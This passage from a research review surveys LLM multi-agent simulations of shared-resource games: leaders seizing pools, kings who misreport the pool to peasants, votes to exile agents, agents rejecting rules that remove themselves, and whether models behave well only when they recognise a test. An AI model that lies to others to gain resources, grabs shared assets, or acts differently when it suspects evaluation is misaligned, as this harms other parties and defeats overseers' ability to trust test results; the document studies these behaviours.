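In *Artificial Leviathan*, robbery fell after a permanent contract had placed every agent under one ruler. Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives a ruler the opposite opportunity. Four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and each ordinary agent may withdraw up to $30 per round. The money that remains doubles, up to the limit of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent that withdraws z dollars in a round when R dollars remain earns

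z/3 + R/4

In one version, a boss moves last, after seeing the others' withdrawals, but has the same $30 limit as they do. In another, a king moves last and may take everything left in the pool. A third version also lets the king announce the size of the pool to the other agents, who cannot check it. The table gives the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per cell.

| Model | No leader | Boss | King | King who can lie |
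|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Power made a large difference for every model except GPT-4o, and even GPT-4o's groups did worse when the king could lie. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the results hardly changed, so the word "king" does not seem to be responsible.

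Greed may not explain what the agents did with power, since a king who takes everything early earns less than one who holds back. If three peasants withdraw $15 each, $75 remains. A king who also withdraws $15 earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20 that round, and the pool refills, so he earns $240 over 12 rounds. A king who takes all $75 in the first round earns $25 and nothing afterwards. As long as the peasants keep to $15, the king's best plan is to withdraw $15 each round until the last and then take everything, for a total of $245.

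The surviving groups of GPT-4o and o3 came close to this plan. Their kings took little at first and a large share in the last round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 percent of the remainder, and the pool collapsed after one round in every run.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this well. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable withdrawal every time, and all six models in the table preferred the long-run strategy to immediate gain in at least 92 percent of questions. GPT-4o-mini could evidently work out a sustainable withdrawal but did not do so as king. One of its kings reasoned that, with $78 remaining, it should withdraw $72 to maximise its payoff, and did not mention the next round.

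The game comes from a laboratory experiment with people, in which 19 kings withdrew $18.16 on average. In the first round of the simulation, GPT-4o's kings withdrew $17.40, Llama's $60 and GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. Several of the language models took much more than the people did, even though the models had income from 11 more rounds to lose and the people, who played only once, had no future income to protect.

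The peasants can also contribute to a collapse. GPT-5's groups preserved the pool in all five runs under a boss and lost it in all five under a king. The leader took almost the same average share of the remainder in both cases, 37.3 percent as boss and 37.5 percent as king. But the other agents took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 64 percent of their decisions under a king and 8 percent under a boss.

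Part of this increase is arithmetic. An equal share shrinks when the pool does, so a peasant can become an overuser by withdrawing the same amount as before. But the peasants' written reasoning also suggests a real change in behaviour. GPT-5 peasants often argued that restraint was pointless when the king could take whatever they left. Withdrawing money early is their only protection against seizure, so a king's power may increase taking even before the king uses it.

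Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool, citing a strong negative correlation between the leader's share of the remainder and the number of rounds survived (r = −0.86 across 11 models). The correlation is partly built into the game, since a very large withdrawal necessarily brings the pool down, so it can't show whether kings or frightened peasants started the decline.

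Kings who could lie misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models in the table. Most of them understated it, which encourages peasants to withdraw less and leaves more for the king.

### Leaders who can only persuade

A leader with less power can help a group take less. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added leaders to a shared fishery based on GovSim. Groups usually had eight agents and lasted up to six cycles. Each cycle, the remaining fish multiplied by a random factor between one and three. The leader announced a fishing policy, saw every agent's catch and opened the discussion, but each agent still chose its own catch in private.

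The leaders' instructions gave them values that ranged from altruistic, through prosocial and individualistic, to competitive. Altruistic leaders were told to value mainly the group's reward, and competitive leaders to do better than the others. Some groups had the same leader throughout, while others elected one of four candidates every cycle. The table covers ten runs of each type of group, all with GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

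| Leadership | Runs that lasted six cycles | Average cycles | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected, average of three mixes of candidates | 63% | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 90% | 5.8 | 221 |
| Permanent altruistic leader | 80% | 5.2 | 182 |
| Permanent individualistic leader | 40% | 3.2 | 165 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 0% | 1.1 | 101 |

Across all their experiments, Faulkner and colleagues found that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more than leaderless groups and lasted more than twice as long. They also did better than the average group with a permanent leader, but that average includes groups with competitive leaders. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups that held elections. Voting helped by keeping out bad leaders, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

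The comparison has a weakness. All the agents in leaderless groups had neutral instructions, but half the agents in elected groups had been candidates with their own values, some of them generous, and perhaps these agents simply fished less.

The catches in groups with one candidate of each type are evidence against this. The four GPT-4o candidates averaged about 7 units per cycle, slightly above the sustainable share of 6.25 from a full lake, so their restraint can't explain why these groups survived longer. The four voters must have fished less than agents in leaderless groups usually did, most likely because of the winning policy.

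A competitive leader caught about 35 of the lake's 100 units per cycle. That catch alone could cause most of the depletion, so the rapid collapse of the groups it led does not show that its policy led the other agents to take more.

Elected leaders also did little to make the catch equal. In the groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive agents caught 11.5 units per cycle, while the altruistic and prosocial agents caught 4.7. The lake lasted longer partly because some members left fish that others took, which measures of the group's survival would not show.

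### Removing a neighbour by vote

Rehm gave this kind of power to the whole group. In a self-governing version of the fishery, agents could write a law each round as a short computer program. A checker ran each proposal on a copy of the world and listed its effects for the voters, who could then pass it by majority. Laws could limit catches, redistribute savings, impose fines or exile an agent. Exile is close to seizure because it takes away one agent's access to the lake and leaves more fish for the others.

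When the lake could feed everyone, making laws seemed to raise the share of runs in which nobody starved and the lake lasted, from 52.5 to 75 percent, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units, enough for only four of the five agents. A group could save the rest by exiling one member in time, but only one of the 40 groups with laws and none of the 40 without them avoided starvation.

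The agents considered removing one another but almost always rejected the idea. Across all three versions of the lake, 17 percent of the 2,171 proposals would have removed an agent whom the checker named to the voters. Only 1.6 percent of these removal proposals passed, compared with 35 percent of proposals to limit catches.

Agents objected to exile much more when they knew which agent would be removed. Rehm put the same removal law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8 percent of the time when the checker named the agent that would be removed immediately, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close this gap. Most of them described the removal in their own words, so they knew that the law would remove someone, and an objection to exile itself would not explain the difference.

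The agents were also less willing to be removed than to remove others. Qwen 3.5 122B supported a rule it had written 85 percent of the time when the rule turned out to catch another agent, but only 3 percent of the time when it caught Qwen itself. But on a standard ballot, agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 percent depending on a single sentence of framing. In Emergence AI's simulation, one agent cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

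Rehm then let one agent in the harshest lake enact any valid law without a majority. Every proposal to exile someone became law, whereas majorities had accepted only 3.4 percent of them. But only 15 percent of the groups under a dictator survived without starvation, a gain that could be due to chance. Groups whose agents still voted but could reason at length did better, with 27.5 percent surviving without starvation, and all 11 of these successful groups had reduced their membership.

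Timing may explain why exile so often failed. All seven groups that first exiled someone by round three succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round six or later. Rehm warns that the early groups may have been healthier to begin with.

Groups whose treasury started with 100 units avoided starvation as often as groups whose agents reasoned for longer, and with much less exile. Agents hardly ever proposed removing anyone, and 27.5 percent of groups got through without starvation. Ten of these 11 groups kept all five members. The voting rules had not changed, so the agents' earlier interest in exile came at least partly from the shortage of food.

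## The view that observed taking is a product of prompts and test design

In Rehm's fishery, one sentence on the ballot could determine whether agents accepted their own removal. Sceptics see such results as a warning about sandboxes in general and argue that taking mostly reflects how the experimenter built the test: the available actions, the story in the prompt, the wording and any clues that the agent is in an experiment. An agent's reluctance to take would then have no fixed value to estimate, because it would change with each new prompt. If the sceptics are right, taking should change a great deal when an experimenter rewrites the prompt but keeps the payoffs, the language model and the neighbours the same.

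### The actions on offer

Agents in a sandbox can take things only in the ways its software allows, so the absence of theft in the Nepalese town and *The Energy Society* was a result of the code. It is harder to notice when the design encourages taking. If a program lists "attack" among a few permitted actions at every step, attacking appears to be an ordinary move, and a model that has learned to use whatever its instructions provide may attack only because the option is listed. The curious thief in *TerraLingua* may likewise have been trying out an available action.

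But the menu of actions can't fully explain what the agents did. An agent that chose at random among the four actions in *Artificial Leviathan* would rob 25 percent of the time and donate just as often. The actual agents robbed in 39 percent of their actions before they had a ruler and never donated. In the starvation trials, all eight models had the same option to attack, and five never used it. Listing the option evidently doesn't make every model attack, but some of the three that did might never have thought of it without the list.

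An experimenter could test this by replacing the word "attack" with a plain description of its effects, or by adding several harmless actions to the menu. If agents were partly choosing at random, attacks would become rarer as the list grew. The experimenter could also drop the menu and let agents write what they want to do, as in Smallville, with software that can carry out a theft if an agent attempts one. This design has its own bias, because an agent that doesn't realise theft is possible will look honest.

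### Familiar stories and textbook games

A language model continues the text it receives. A prompt about two starving agents alone on a grid resembles the start of a survival story, and the sceptic claims that the model writes the next scene instead of deciding what to do. On this view, GPT-4o made fewer attacks once the prompt mentioned a game because the genre had changed.

Some prompts also resemble published experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of social simulations with language models, cites Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape study as an example of a design so famous that models can easily infer its purpose. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg call this danger data leakage, because a pattern that seems to emerge among the agents may come from an earlier study in the model's training data.

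A model that recognises a dilemma could take more or less as a result. In a dilemma about a shared fishery, it may draw on the moral of restraint or on the textbook solution for a selfish player, which is to overfish. Knowledge of theory affects people too. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1991 study by Carter and Irons in which economics students were more likely to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

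One remedy would be to use models whose training data contains nothing about the experiment. The researchers suggest models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. Sugarscape dates from 1996, so a model trained only on text up to 1950 could not recall it. But such a model might fish poorly, as the smaller models in Gupta and colleagues' study did, so the comparison would need a modern model of similar ability.

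### How often models recognise an experiment

For the September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles*, researchers collected 576 simulations from 350 papers and asked six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to infer each simulation's purpose from its instructions. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases.

The rate was 91 percent for public goods games and common-pool resources, and 25 percent for open-ended agent societies. At least half of the models recognised the purpose of about nine in ten simulations of the first kind, but of only one in eight of the second. The second group has at most ten simulations, but the gap suggests that models recognise experiments on overuse much more easily than open worlds in which theft is one possibility among many.

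In an earlier pilot by the same researchers, models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 had a recognition rate of 50.8 percent. The researchers conclude that recognition increases as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the different selection of experiments.

These figures do not directly measure evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. The researchers asked the models outright about the simulation's purpose, but an agent deciding how many fish to catch is not asked and may never think about that purpose. A model can also know that a game concerns cooperation without believing that anyone is checking its behaviour.

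Recognition matters here only if it changes what agents do. The most direct evidence in *The PIMMUR Principles* concerns friendship. The psychologist Fritz Heider theorized that relations among three people tend towards balance, as when two friends share an enemy. In the original simulation, agents saw a list of who liked whom before updating their own relations, and they often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. Of the groups of three, 60.7 percent ended up balanced. The figure fell to 34.4 percent when the researchers hid the list, gave the agents varied profiles and let them work out the relations through conversation.

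The researchers then introduced the changes separately. Conversation alone made almost no difference. The version with varied profiles lowered the balanced share by 14 percentage points, and the version that hid the experiment's purpose lowered it by 26. The second drop nearly equals the effect of the entire redesign, so this version may have included the earlier changes too. In that case, concealment itself would account for about 12 points. Hiding the list also removed information that agents needed to balance their relations, so part of the drop may be unrelated to recognition.

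It is unclear whether an agent that suspects a test would steal more or less. The agent may hold back because someone is watching, or steal freely because no real person will be harmed.

### Labels that change the catch

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* provides the clearest evidence that wording can change overuse while the payoffs stay the same. The August 2026 study used the GovSim fishery and added a few lines to each agent's instructions about its relations with the others. In one version, these lines gave a score for attitude, where 1 meant kindness and affection and −1 meant hostility and resentment. Other versions labelled how far agents trusted one another's statements, or how readily they followed one another's proposals, which the researchers call influence.

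Each group received a score of up to 100. Three quarters of the score depends on how long the fish last, how many runs reach the end and how rarely agents overuse the stock. The rest depends on how large the catch is and how equally it is shared. The table shows how much higher groups of three scored when every label was positive than when every label was negative, with five runs per condition.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
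|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

Ten of the 12 differences are clearly above zero, based on the researchers' 95 percent confidence intervals. The exceptions are Qwen's results for attitude and influence. Intervals based on five runs tend to be too narrow, but the effect on GPT-4.1 covers most of the scale, so it is hard to attribute to chance.

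However, this is not purely an effect of wording. The instructions tell agents to consider their relations in every decision, so a model that overfishes among enemies may be following that instruction. The labels also indicate how an agent's neighbours are likely to behave, so the population view predicts the same result.

Another result is harder to explain in either of these ways. When the instructions stated that all relations were neutral, groups of three scored lower than groups with no labels in 11 of 12 comparisons. If neutral labels made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the three comparisons for each model share a baseline. The agents may have expected goodwill by default and read "neutral" as less friendly than that.

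Small changes in the labels' layout also affected scores. In groups of five, the researchers labelled only four pairs of agents and varied which four. With positive influence labels, Llama scored 41 points higher than without labels when the pairs formed a chain, but only 0.3 points higher when they formed a branching tree. GPT-4.1 stayed close to its unlabelled score in every layout, which suggests that negative labels accounted for most of the labels' effect on that model.

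The researchers tested a paraphrase and a different order of statements only in a separate debate task. In that task, positive influence labels increased agreement by 31.9 percentage points with the original wording, 39.6 with the paraphrase and 43.3 with the new order. It is still unknown whether the fishery results would hold under the same changes.

### Instructions that contain the result

The sceptics' simplest objection is that many prompts tell agents to produce the behaviour under study. The six models used as judges in *The PIMMUR Principles* flagged 50.6 percent of the prompts for excessive steering, but the rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27 percent. Agreement with human reviewers was only moderate on average, partly because the models often classified ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

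In a rerun of a fake news simulation, removing one instruction from the original prompt reduced the average share of agents who believed the false story from 56 percent to 33 percent. The instruction told agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. The difference was still 16 points after the researchers reworded the prompts, so the instruction's meaning mattered and not just its exact words. The taking in *Artificial Leviathan* may likewise be a product of its instructions to act selfishly.

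One result that survived a stricter design came from a study of how social networks grow, in which a few agents collect most of the links. The original prompt told each newcomer how many friends the others had. In the researchers' new version, agents got to know one another through conversation, and the distribution of links was statistically indistinguishable from the old one. None of the five studies the researchers repeated was about theft or overuse, so they illustrate what prompts can do but can't be used to estimate how much observed taking is an artefact.

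### Whether the results describe people

Much of the methodological criticism concerns simulations that are supposed to represent human beings. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 of them to see how their creators had checked the results. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 used such judgements as their main evidence. About half included some objective comparison with outside data. One person classified all the studies, so the counts may contain errors.

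*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of the review, argues that language models may make the old problems of simulation worse. Researchers cannot easily work out why a model gave a particular answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers. The published version also warns that internal checks have limited value, because a result that holds under every change of setting may still be wrong about the world outside the simulation.

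Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested the match with human data directly. They asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and economic choices. In its basic form, their score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's prediction and U gives every answer the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose 70 percent of people keep some money and 30 percent share it. A model that predicts 58 and 42 percent scores 40, while one that predicts 90 and 10 scores zero, no better than assuming an even split.

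The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Newer models may do better. Instruction tuning improved predictions when most people gave the same answer but worsened them when people disagreed. It may therefore also worsen simulations of choices about taking, where people probably differ a lot. The test used single questions with no interaction, so it provides little evidence about how a group develops over time.

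These results weaken any claim that a simulated theft rate, such as the one in *Law in Silico*, matches the rate among people. They weaken studies of AI agents themselves much less, because a simulation that portrays people badly may still be informative about the agents. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly excludes from its scope studies of whether a group of machines shows a particular behaviour.

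### Restraint without a norm

Researchers can also misidentify the cause of real behaviour in a sandbox. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that cooperation alone does not show that a social norm exists. Agents may contribute because they think they should, because they are copying others or because they benefit from it. Under the definition the paper uses, a norm also requires shared beliefs about what others typically do and what one should do.

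They tested this with 12 agents in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, agents received 10 units and decided how many to pay into a common fund, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Contributors therefore got back only 0.4 units for each unit they paid in. In some versions, every agent also had to state privately after each round what contribution was typical and what was acceptable, and the program included the answers in later prompts.

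The questions themselves raised contributions by 0.58 units for GPT-4o-mini, 0.93 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 1.02 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.39 for Mistral 7B, with ten runs per condition. An experimenter who added such questions only to measure norms would also have raised contributions.

The answers also predicted what agents did next. On average across the four models, an agent that gave one unit less than it considered acceptable raised its next contribution by about 0.21 units, with its gap from the typical contribution held constant. The increase was close to zero for GPT-4o-mini, although that model named no acceptable amount about a quarter of the time. The questions made GPT-4o-mini more generous too, but there is little sign that a belief about what was right guided its later adjustments.

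The same problem arises when agents don't steal. The agents in Emergence AI's all-Claude town may have shared a norm against stealing, followed the written rules, or copied neighbours who didn't steal. These explanations predict different behaviour when a thief arrives or the rules disappear, but a crime count of zero is consistent with all three.

### Deployed agents have prompts too

Defenders of the sandboxes can answer that a real agent also acts on a prompt and a list of tools. A company that deploys a purchasing agent writes its role, its goal and the descriptions of its tools. If a few words can turn restraint into overuse in a simulated fishery, a careless operator's wording may have the same effect in a business, so experimenters should also measure how sensitive an agent is to wording.

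When attack rates vary with wording, a fixed number of trials gives a better estimate of the average if the trials are divided among several wordings. Suppose a model's attack rate averages 40 percent over many reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings. An experimenter who runs 100 trials with one wording will typically miss the average by about 20 points, and more trials with that wording will hardly help. Running ten trials with each of ten wordings reduces the typical error to about 8 points.

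The artefact view also does not easily explain differences between models. The prompt in the starvation trials may have suggested an attack, but something about the models determined whether they attacked.

The defence works better for the effects of wording and menus than for the effects of an agent recognising an experiment. Operators also write prompts, so prompt effects can carry over from a sandbox to a deployed agent. But if an agent behaves well because it recognises an experiment, it may not do so in ordinary work, and varying the prompt will not reveal this as long as every version still looks like an experiment. The defence also requires test prompts to resemble those operators write, and few businesses would give an agent a prompt saying that it is starving on a grid, as some simulations do.

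### Checks that separate a tendency from an artefact

Several of the experiments included a check of this kind, though some of the checks concerned behaviour other than taking.

| Check | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the prompt | *Relational Priors*, debate task only | The effect kept its direction but varied in size |
| Replace loaded names with neutral ones | *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, two models | Results hardly changed |
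| Tell a different story with the same payoffs | Piatti and colleagues | Agents did better with fish than with sheep or pollution |
| Disguise the experiment | *The PIMMUR Principles*, friendship task | Balanced groups fell from 61 to 34 percent |
| Withhold the payoff rules | Gupta and colleagues | Models differed more than starting norms did |

Using neutral names tests whether agents are reacting to a word. Borah's result suggests they are not, but he renamed the roles, and a word such as "attack" or "steal" may influence agents more than "king". Changing the story tests whether agents respond to the payoffs or to the setting. Piatti and colleagues' three stories are recognisable as dilemmas about a shared resource, so they do little to conceal the experiment.

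Withholding the payoffs makes it harder for a model to recite a known solution, because the agent has to learn from its own results. It also makes the task more difficult, so agents may take too much by mistake. An experimenter would need a matching version with the rules stated in order to tell recall from poor learning.

The most informative test of seizure would combine these checks and also vary the gain from robbery. A model with a stable tendency to rob should do so at similar rates under different names and stories, as long as the gain stays the same. If robbery stops when the word "steal" is removed from the menu, the word was prompting it. If the rate rises and falls with the gain under every description, the agents are responding to payoffs. If a model robs only in the disguised version, it probably behaved well in the plain version because it recognised the test.

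## Whether appropriation parameters can be estimated from these simulations

An experimenter who varies the gain from robbery could learn whether a model has a stable tendency to rob, and could also estimate some parameters of the conflict model. Most of the parameters cannot be estimated this way, because the experimenter chose their values when writing the sandbox.

### What the code fixes

A simulation's code sets the odds of a successful robbery, the loot, the damage and the harvest, so anyone can look them up there. The agents' behaviour shows only how they respond to these quantities. Even that is hard to work out, since a low rate of robbery could come from poor odds, little loot, good harvests, scruples or a failure to think of robbing. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that behaviour alone cannot show which of several sets of values produced it.

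In each simulation below, the researchers fixed the odds, the gain and the return. The last column lists the main things they varied.

| Simulation | Chance that taking succeeds | What the taker gains | Return to production or restraint | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Depends on the difference in strength | Some of the target's food or land | Land times a random yield | Memory, sampling, group size, personality scores, spread of strengths |
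| Masumori and Ikegami, starvation trials | No chance of failure listed | The victim's energy | None | Model, one sentence |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | No contest | 10 units per tap | None | Model, starting power |
| *TerraLingua* | Victim cannot defend | Part of the victim's energy | Food found on the grid | Food supply, memory, readable notes |
| Piatti and colleagues | No contest | Each ton caught | Remaining fish double | Model, story, discussion, hint |
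| *Draining the Energy Commons* | No contest | Energy drawn from the reserve | Reserve regrows | Model, rate of regrowth, reasoning effort |
| *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* | Nobody can stop the king | Whatever is left in the pool | Remaining money doubles | Model, the leader's powers |

A few of these changes altered payoffs. The energy study used four rates of regrowth, and *TerraLingua* had a version with plentiful food. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the stated penalty for stealing a handbag. But researchers do not appear to have varied the loot or the formula for winning in simulations where agents could rob one another.

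Dai and colleagues came closest to estimating an appropriation parameter when they varied the spread of the agents' strengths, which changes how one-sided a typical fight is. They ran three trials for each value and found mostly weak correlations between the settings they varied and the agents' behavior. The agents began with no information about their rivals' strengths, so they could notice the change only through the fights they won and lost.

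### Reading decisiveness off a robbery rate

In the conflict model, each agent puts m/(1 + m) of its resources into fighting, so a fighting share of s implies that m = s/(1 − s). The agents in *Artificial Leviathan* spent 39.1 percent of their actions on robbery before they had a ruler. Treating that percentage as the fighting share would give m = 0.391/0.609, or about 0.64.

The same calculation gives 0.04 for the period under a ruler, when robbery fell to 3.7 percent but the program still used the same formula for fights. It gives infinity for the runs with stricter sampling, in which agents did nothing but rob and resist. The version of the model for nine agents contesting a single pool gives an m of 0.08 for the original 39.1 percent. These values cannot all be correct for the same formula.

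The calculation fails because agents in the basic model choose their fighting effort, whereas those in *Artificial Leviathan* had a fixed strength. An agent that robbed more often was no more likely to win each fight. The odds of winning also followed the difference form, which has no parameter m, and a robber fought for one target's goods, not for everybody's output as in the basic model.

Even in a world that matched the model, an agent's scruples would show up as a lower m.

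### A choice model with two unknowns

A more useful approach takes the payoffs from the code and estimates only the agent's response to them. Economists often do this with a logit model, which here takes the form

log-odds of taking = b × (payoff from taking − payoff from producing) − k

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of taking to the chance of not taking, so they are zero when an agent takes half the time. The coefficient b measures how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. The constant k is the agent's reluctance to take, and is unrelated to the k in Hirshleifer's difference form. An agent with a b of zero ignores payoffs, while one with a very large b takes whenever the gain exceeds k/b and never otherwise.

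The model can be applied to existing data from GPT-4o's starvation trials. Under the original instructions, five in six trials contained an attack, so the log-odds were ln 5, or 1.61. With an added sentence about a game, one in six did, so the log-odds were −1.61. The added sentence did not change the payoffs. If it also did not change b, then k rose by 3.22, which divides the odds of an attack by 25.

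This estimate is very rough because each condition had only six trials. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 6.3, and an exact test does not rule out zero. The estimate is also for pairs of agents. If the two agents in a trial decided independently, the shift in k for a single agent was about 2.7.

The rules in these trials told agents that they could "attack and kill" others, but Masumori and Ikegami report that preliminary runs with "attack and eliminate", or with "attack" alone, produced comparable behaviour. On that evidence, GPT-4o's k depended more on whether the situation was a game than on which verb described the killing.

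### Why the gain has to vary

The starvation trials give the change in k but not its level. An attack brought 20 units of energy, and the agents had no other way to gain any, so the difference in payoffs was always 20. Any value of b therefore fits the data, as long as k is adjusted to match.

| Assumed b | k, original instructions | k, with game sentence | Predicted attack rate if the victim held 10 units, original instructions |
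|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 3% |

The agent in the first row has a slight taste for attacking, while the agent in the last row has strong scruples that a gain of 20 units is just large enough to overcome. Both attack in 83 percent of trials when the victim holds 20 units, but they behave very differently when the victim holds 10. With only one level of gain, the experimenter also cannot rule out that the game sentence changed b by making the agent care less about energy.

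Two levels of gain are enough to estimate b and k separately. Suppose an agent attacks in 30 percent of trials when the gain is 10 units and in 70 percent when it is 30. The log-odds rise from −0.85 to 0.85, an increase of 1.69 over 20 units, so b is 0.085 and k is 1.69. A third level would test the model, which with these values predicts attacks in 93 percent of trials at a gain of 50.

Models that never attack are harder to measure. Zero attacks in six trials is compatible with a true attack rate of up to 39 percent, so the experimenter can say only that the log-odds of attacking were probably below −0.45. To estimate k for GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, the experimenter would have to raise the gain until the model attacked at least occasionally. If it never attacked at any gain, the experiment would give a lower bound on its reluctance, which could still be useful.

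Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the logit model exactly describes a language model that answers with a single token. The language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. The log-odds between two answers equal the difference between their scores, divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are.

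Halving the temperature therefore doubles both b and k. Masumori and Ikegami used a temperature of 0.7. If their agents had chosen whether to attack with a single token, the same scores at 0.35 would have produced attack rates of 96 and 4 percent instead of 83 and 17, and k would have seemed to rise by 6.4. Their agents wrote out their thoughts before acting, so the effect would be less regular. But the ratio k/b stays the same when the temperature changes, at least for single-token answers. It is the gain, in energy or money, at which the agent takes half the time, so it is a better number to report than k.

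Buchanan and Foster gave models a choice between investments with different returns and risks. All 12 models in their estimates were risk-averse, to differing degrees. Moving an option within the menu could change how much a model valued it, and adding a plainly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. An estimate of k from one fixed menu may therefore partly reflect a preference for whichever action is listed first.

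The agent's beliefs about payoffs also matter. In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had language models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. They varied the stakes and whether the opponent was a human or an AI, and found that behaviour differed widely but was predictable given these two factors. Some models made large offers that looked altruistic, but their reasoning showed that they were allowing for the risk of rejection. Similarly, an agent that refrains from robbery because it expects revenge would seem to have a high k, although its estimate of the payoff explains the restraint.

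### Experiments with people who could produce or steal

Economists have faced these problems with human participants, and their experiments show which quantities to vary. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox of power, Hirshleifer's prediction that unequal wealth tends to even out. Participants divided their resources between producing joint income and fighting over it, with decisiveness set either low (m = 1) or high (m = 4). Poorer participants tended to catch up when decisiveness was low, while richer ones could keep or extend their lead when it was high. In the worked example with equal agents, the same change in m would raise the fighting share from 50 to 80 percent.

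Carter and Anderton (2001) separated attack from defence in *An experimental test of a predator-prey model of appropriation*. One participant divided resources between production and defence, and a second, after seeing this division, chose between production and predation. The researchers varied how effective predation was against defence, and the choices broadly followed the theory. This order of moves helps estimation because the predator knows the defence it faces.

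In *Anarchy in the laboratory* (2005), Duffy and Kim let participants choose to be producers or predators, and producers decided how much to spend on guarding their output. Predation persisted without a state. When Duffy and Kim introduced a government that set the level of defence, more people chose to produce. Powell and Wilson (2008) also let people produce or plunder in *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, and their groups lost a good part of their potential income to plunder.

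Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) gave participants more freedom in *Exchange, theft, and the social formation of property*. In a small virtual economy with no outside authority to protect property, people could talk and could make, trade and take goods. Some groups agreed through conversation not to take one another's goods, which let them specialise and trade. This design is the closest to the open worlds in which researchers put language models, but the least suited to estimating parameters, because conversation changes participants' expectations.

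The first two experiments are better templates because they vary the technology of conflict, have explicit rules and have a theoretical prediction for each treatment. Their incentives, however, do not carry over to language models. Economists pay participants according to their results, which gives people their own reason to care about the payoffs, whereas energy points matter to a language model only as far as its instructions and training make them matter. A language model's b therefore partly measures how well it follows instructions to earn points.

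### Language models in contest games

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) entered people and language models in tournaments of the Colonel Blotto game. In this game, two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. In their version, two presidential candidates each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and the candidate who won more states won the match. Each strategy played every other strategy once.

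People took all top ten places in both tournaments that included models. The later tournament had 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 language models, none newer than 2025. The human strategies won an average of 4.63 states per match, and the models' strategies won 4.37.

Many of the models split their trips almost equally. Splitting 100 trips equally across nine states gives 11 per state with one left over, and 27 percent of the models' strategies gave more than 11 trips to only one state, compared with 7 percent of human strategies. An opponent can beat such a split by giving up one state. With 12 trips in eight states and 4 in the ninth, it wins at least seven states and ties or wins another. The most reliable strategies concentrated their trips further, putting many in five states and few in the other four.

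The title's "not yet" fits the average model better than it fits the best ones. The maximum possible score in the last tournament was 413 points, and the published scores imply an average of about 238 for people and 175 for models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 about 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268. All four beat the human average but scored well below the winner's 357. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 178, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with 67.

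These scores measure how well the agents chose, which varied a great deal between models. They provide no evidence about reluctance, because a Blotto player cannot produce anything with trips it holds back, so even the most peaceful player has no reason to hold any back. Decisiveness does not vary, since one extra trip always wins the state.

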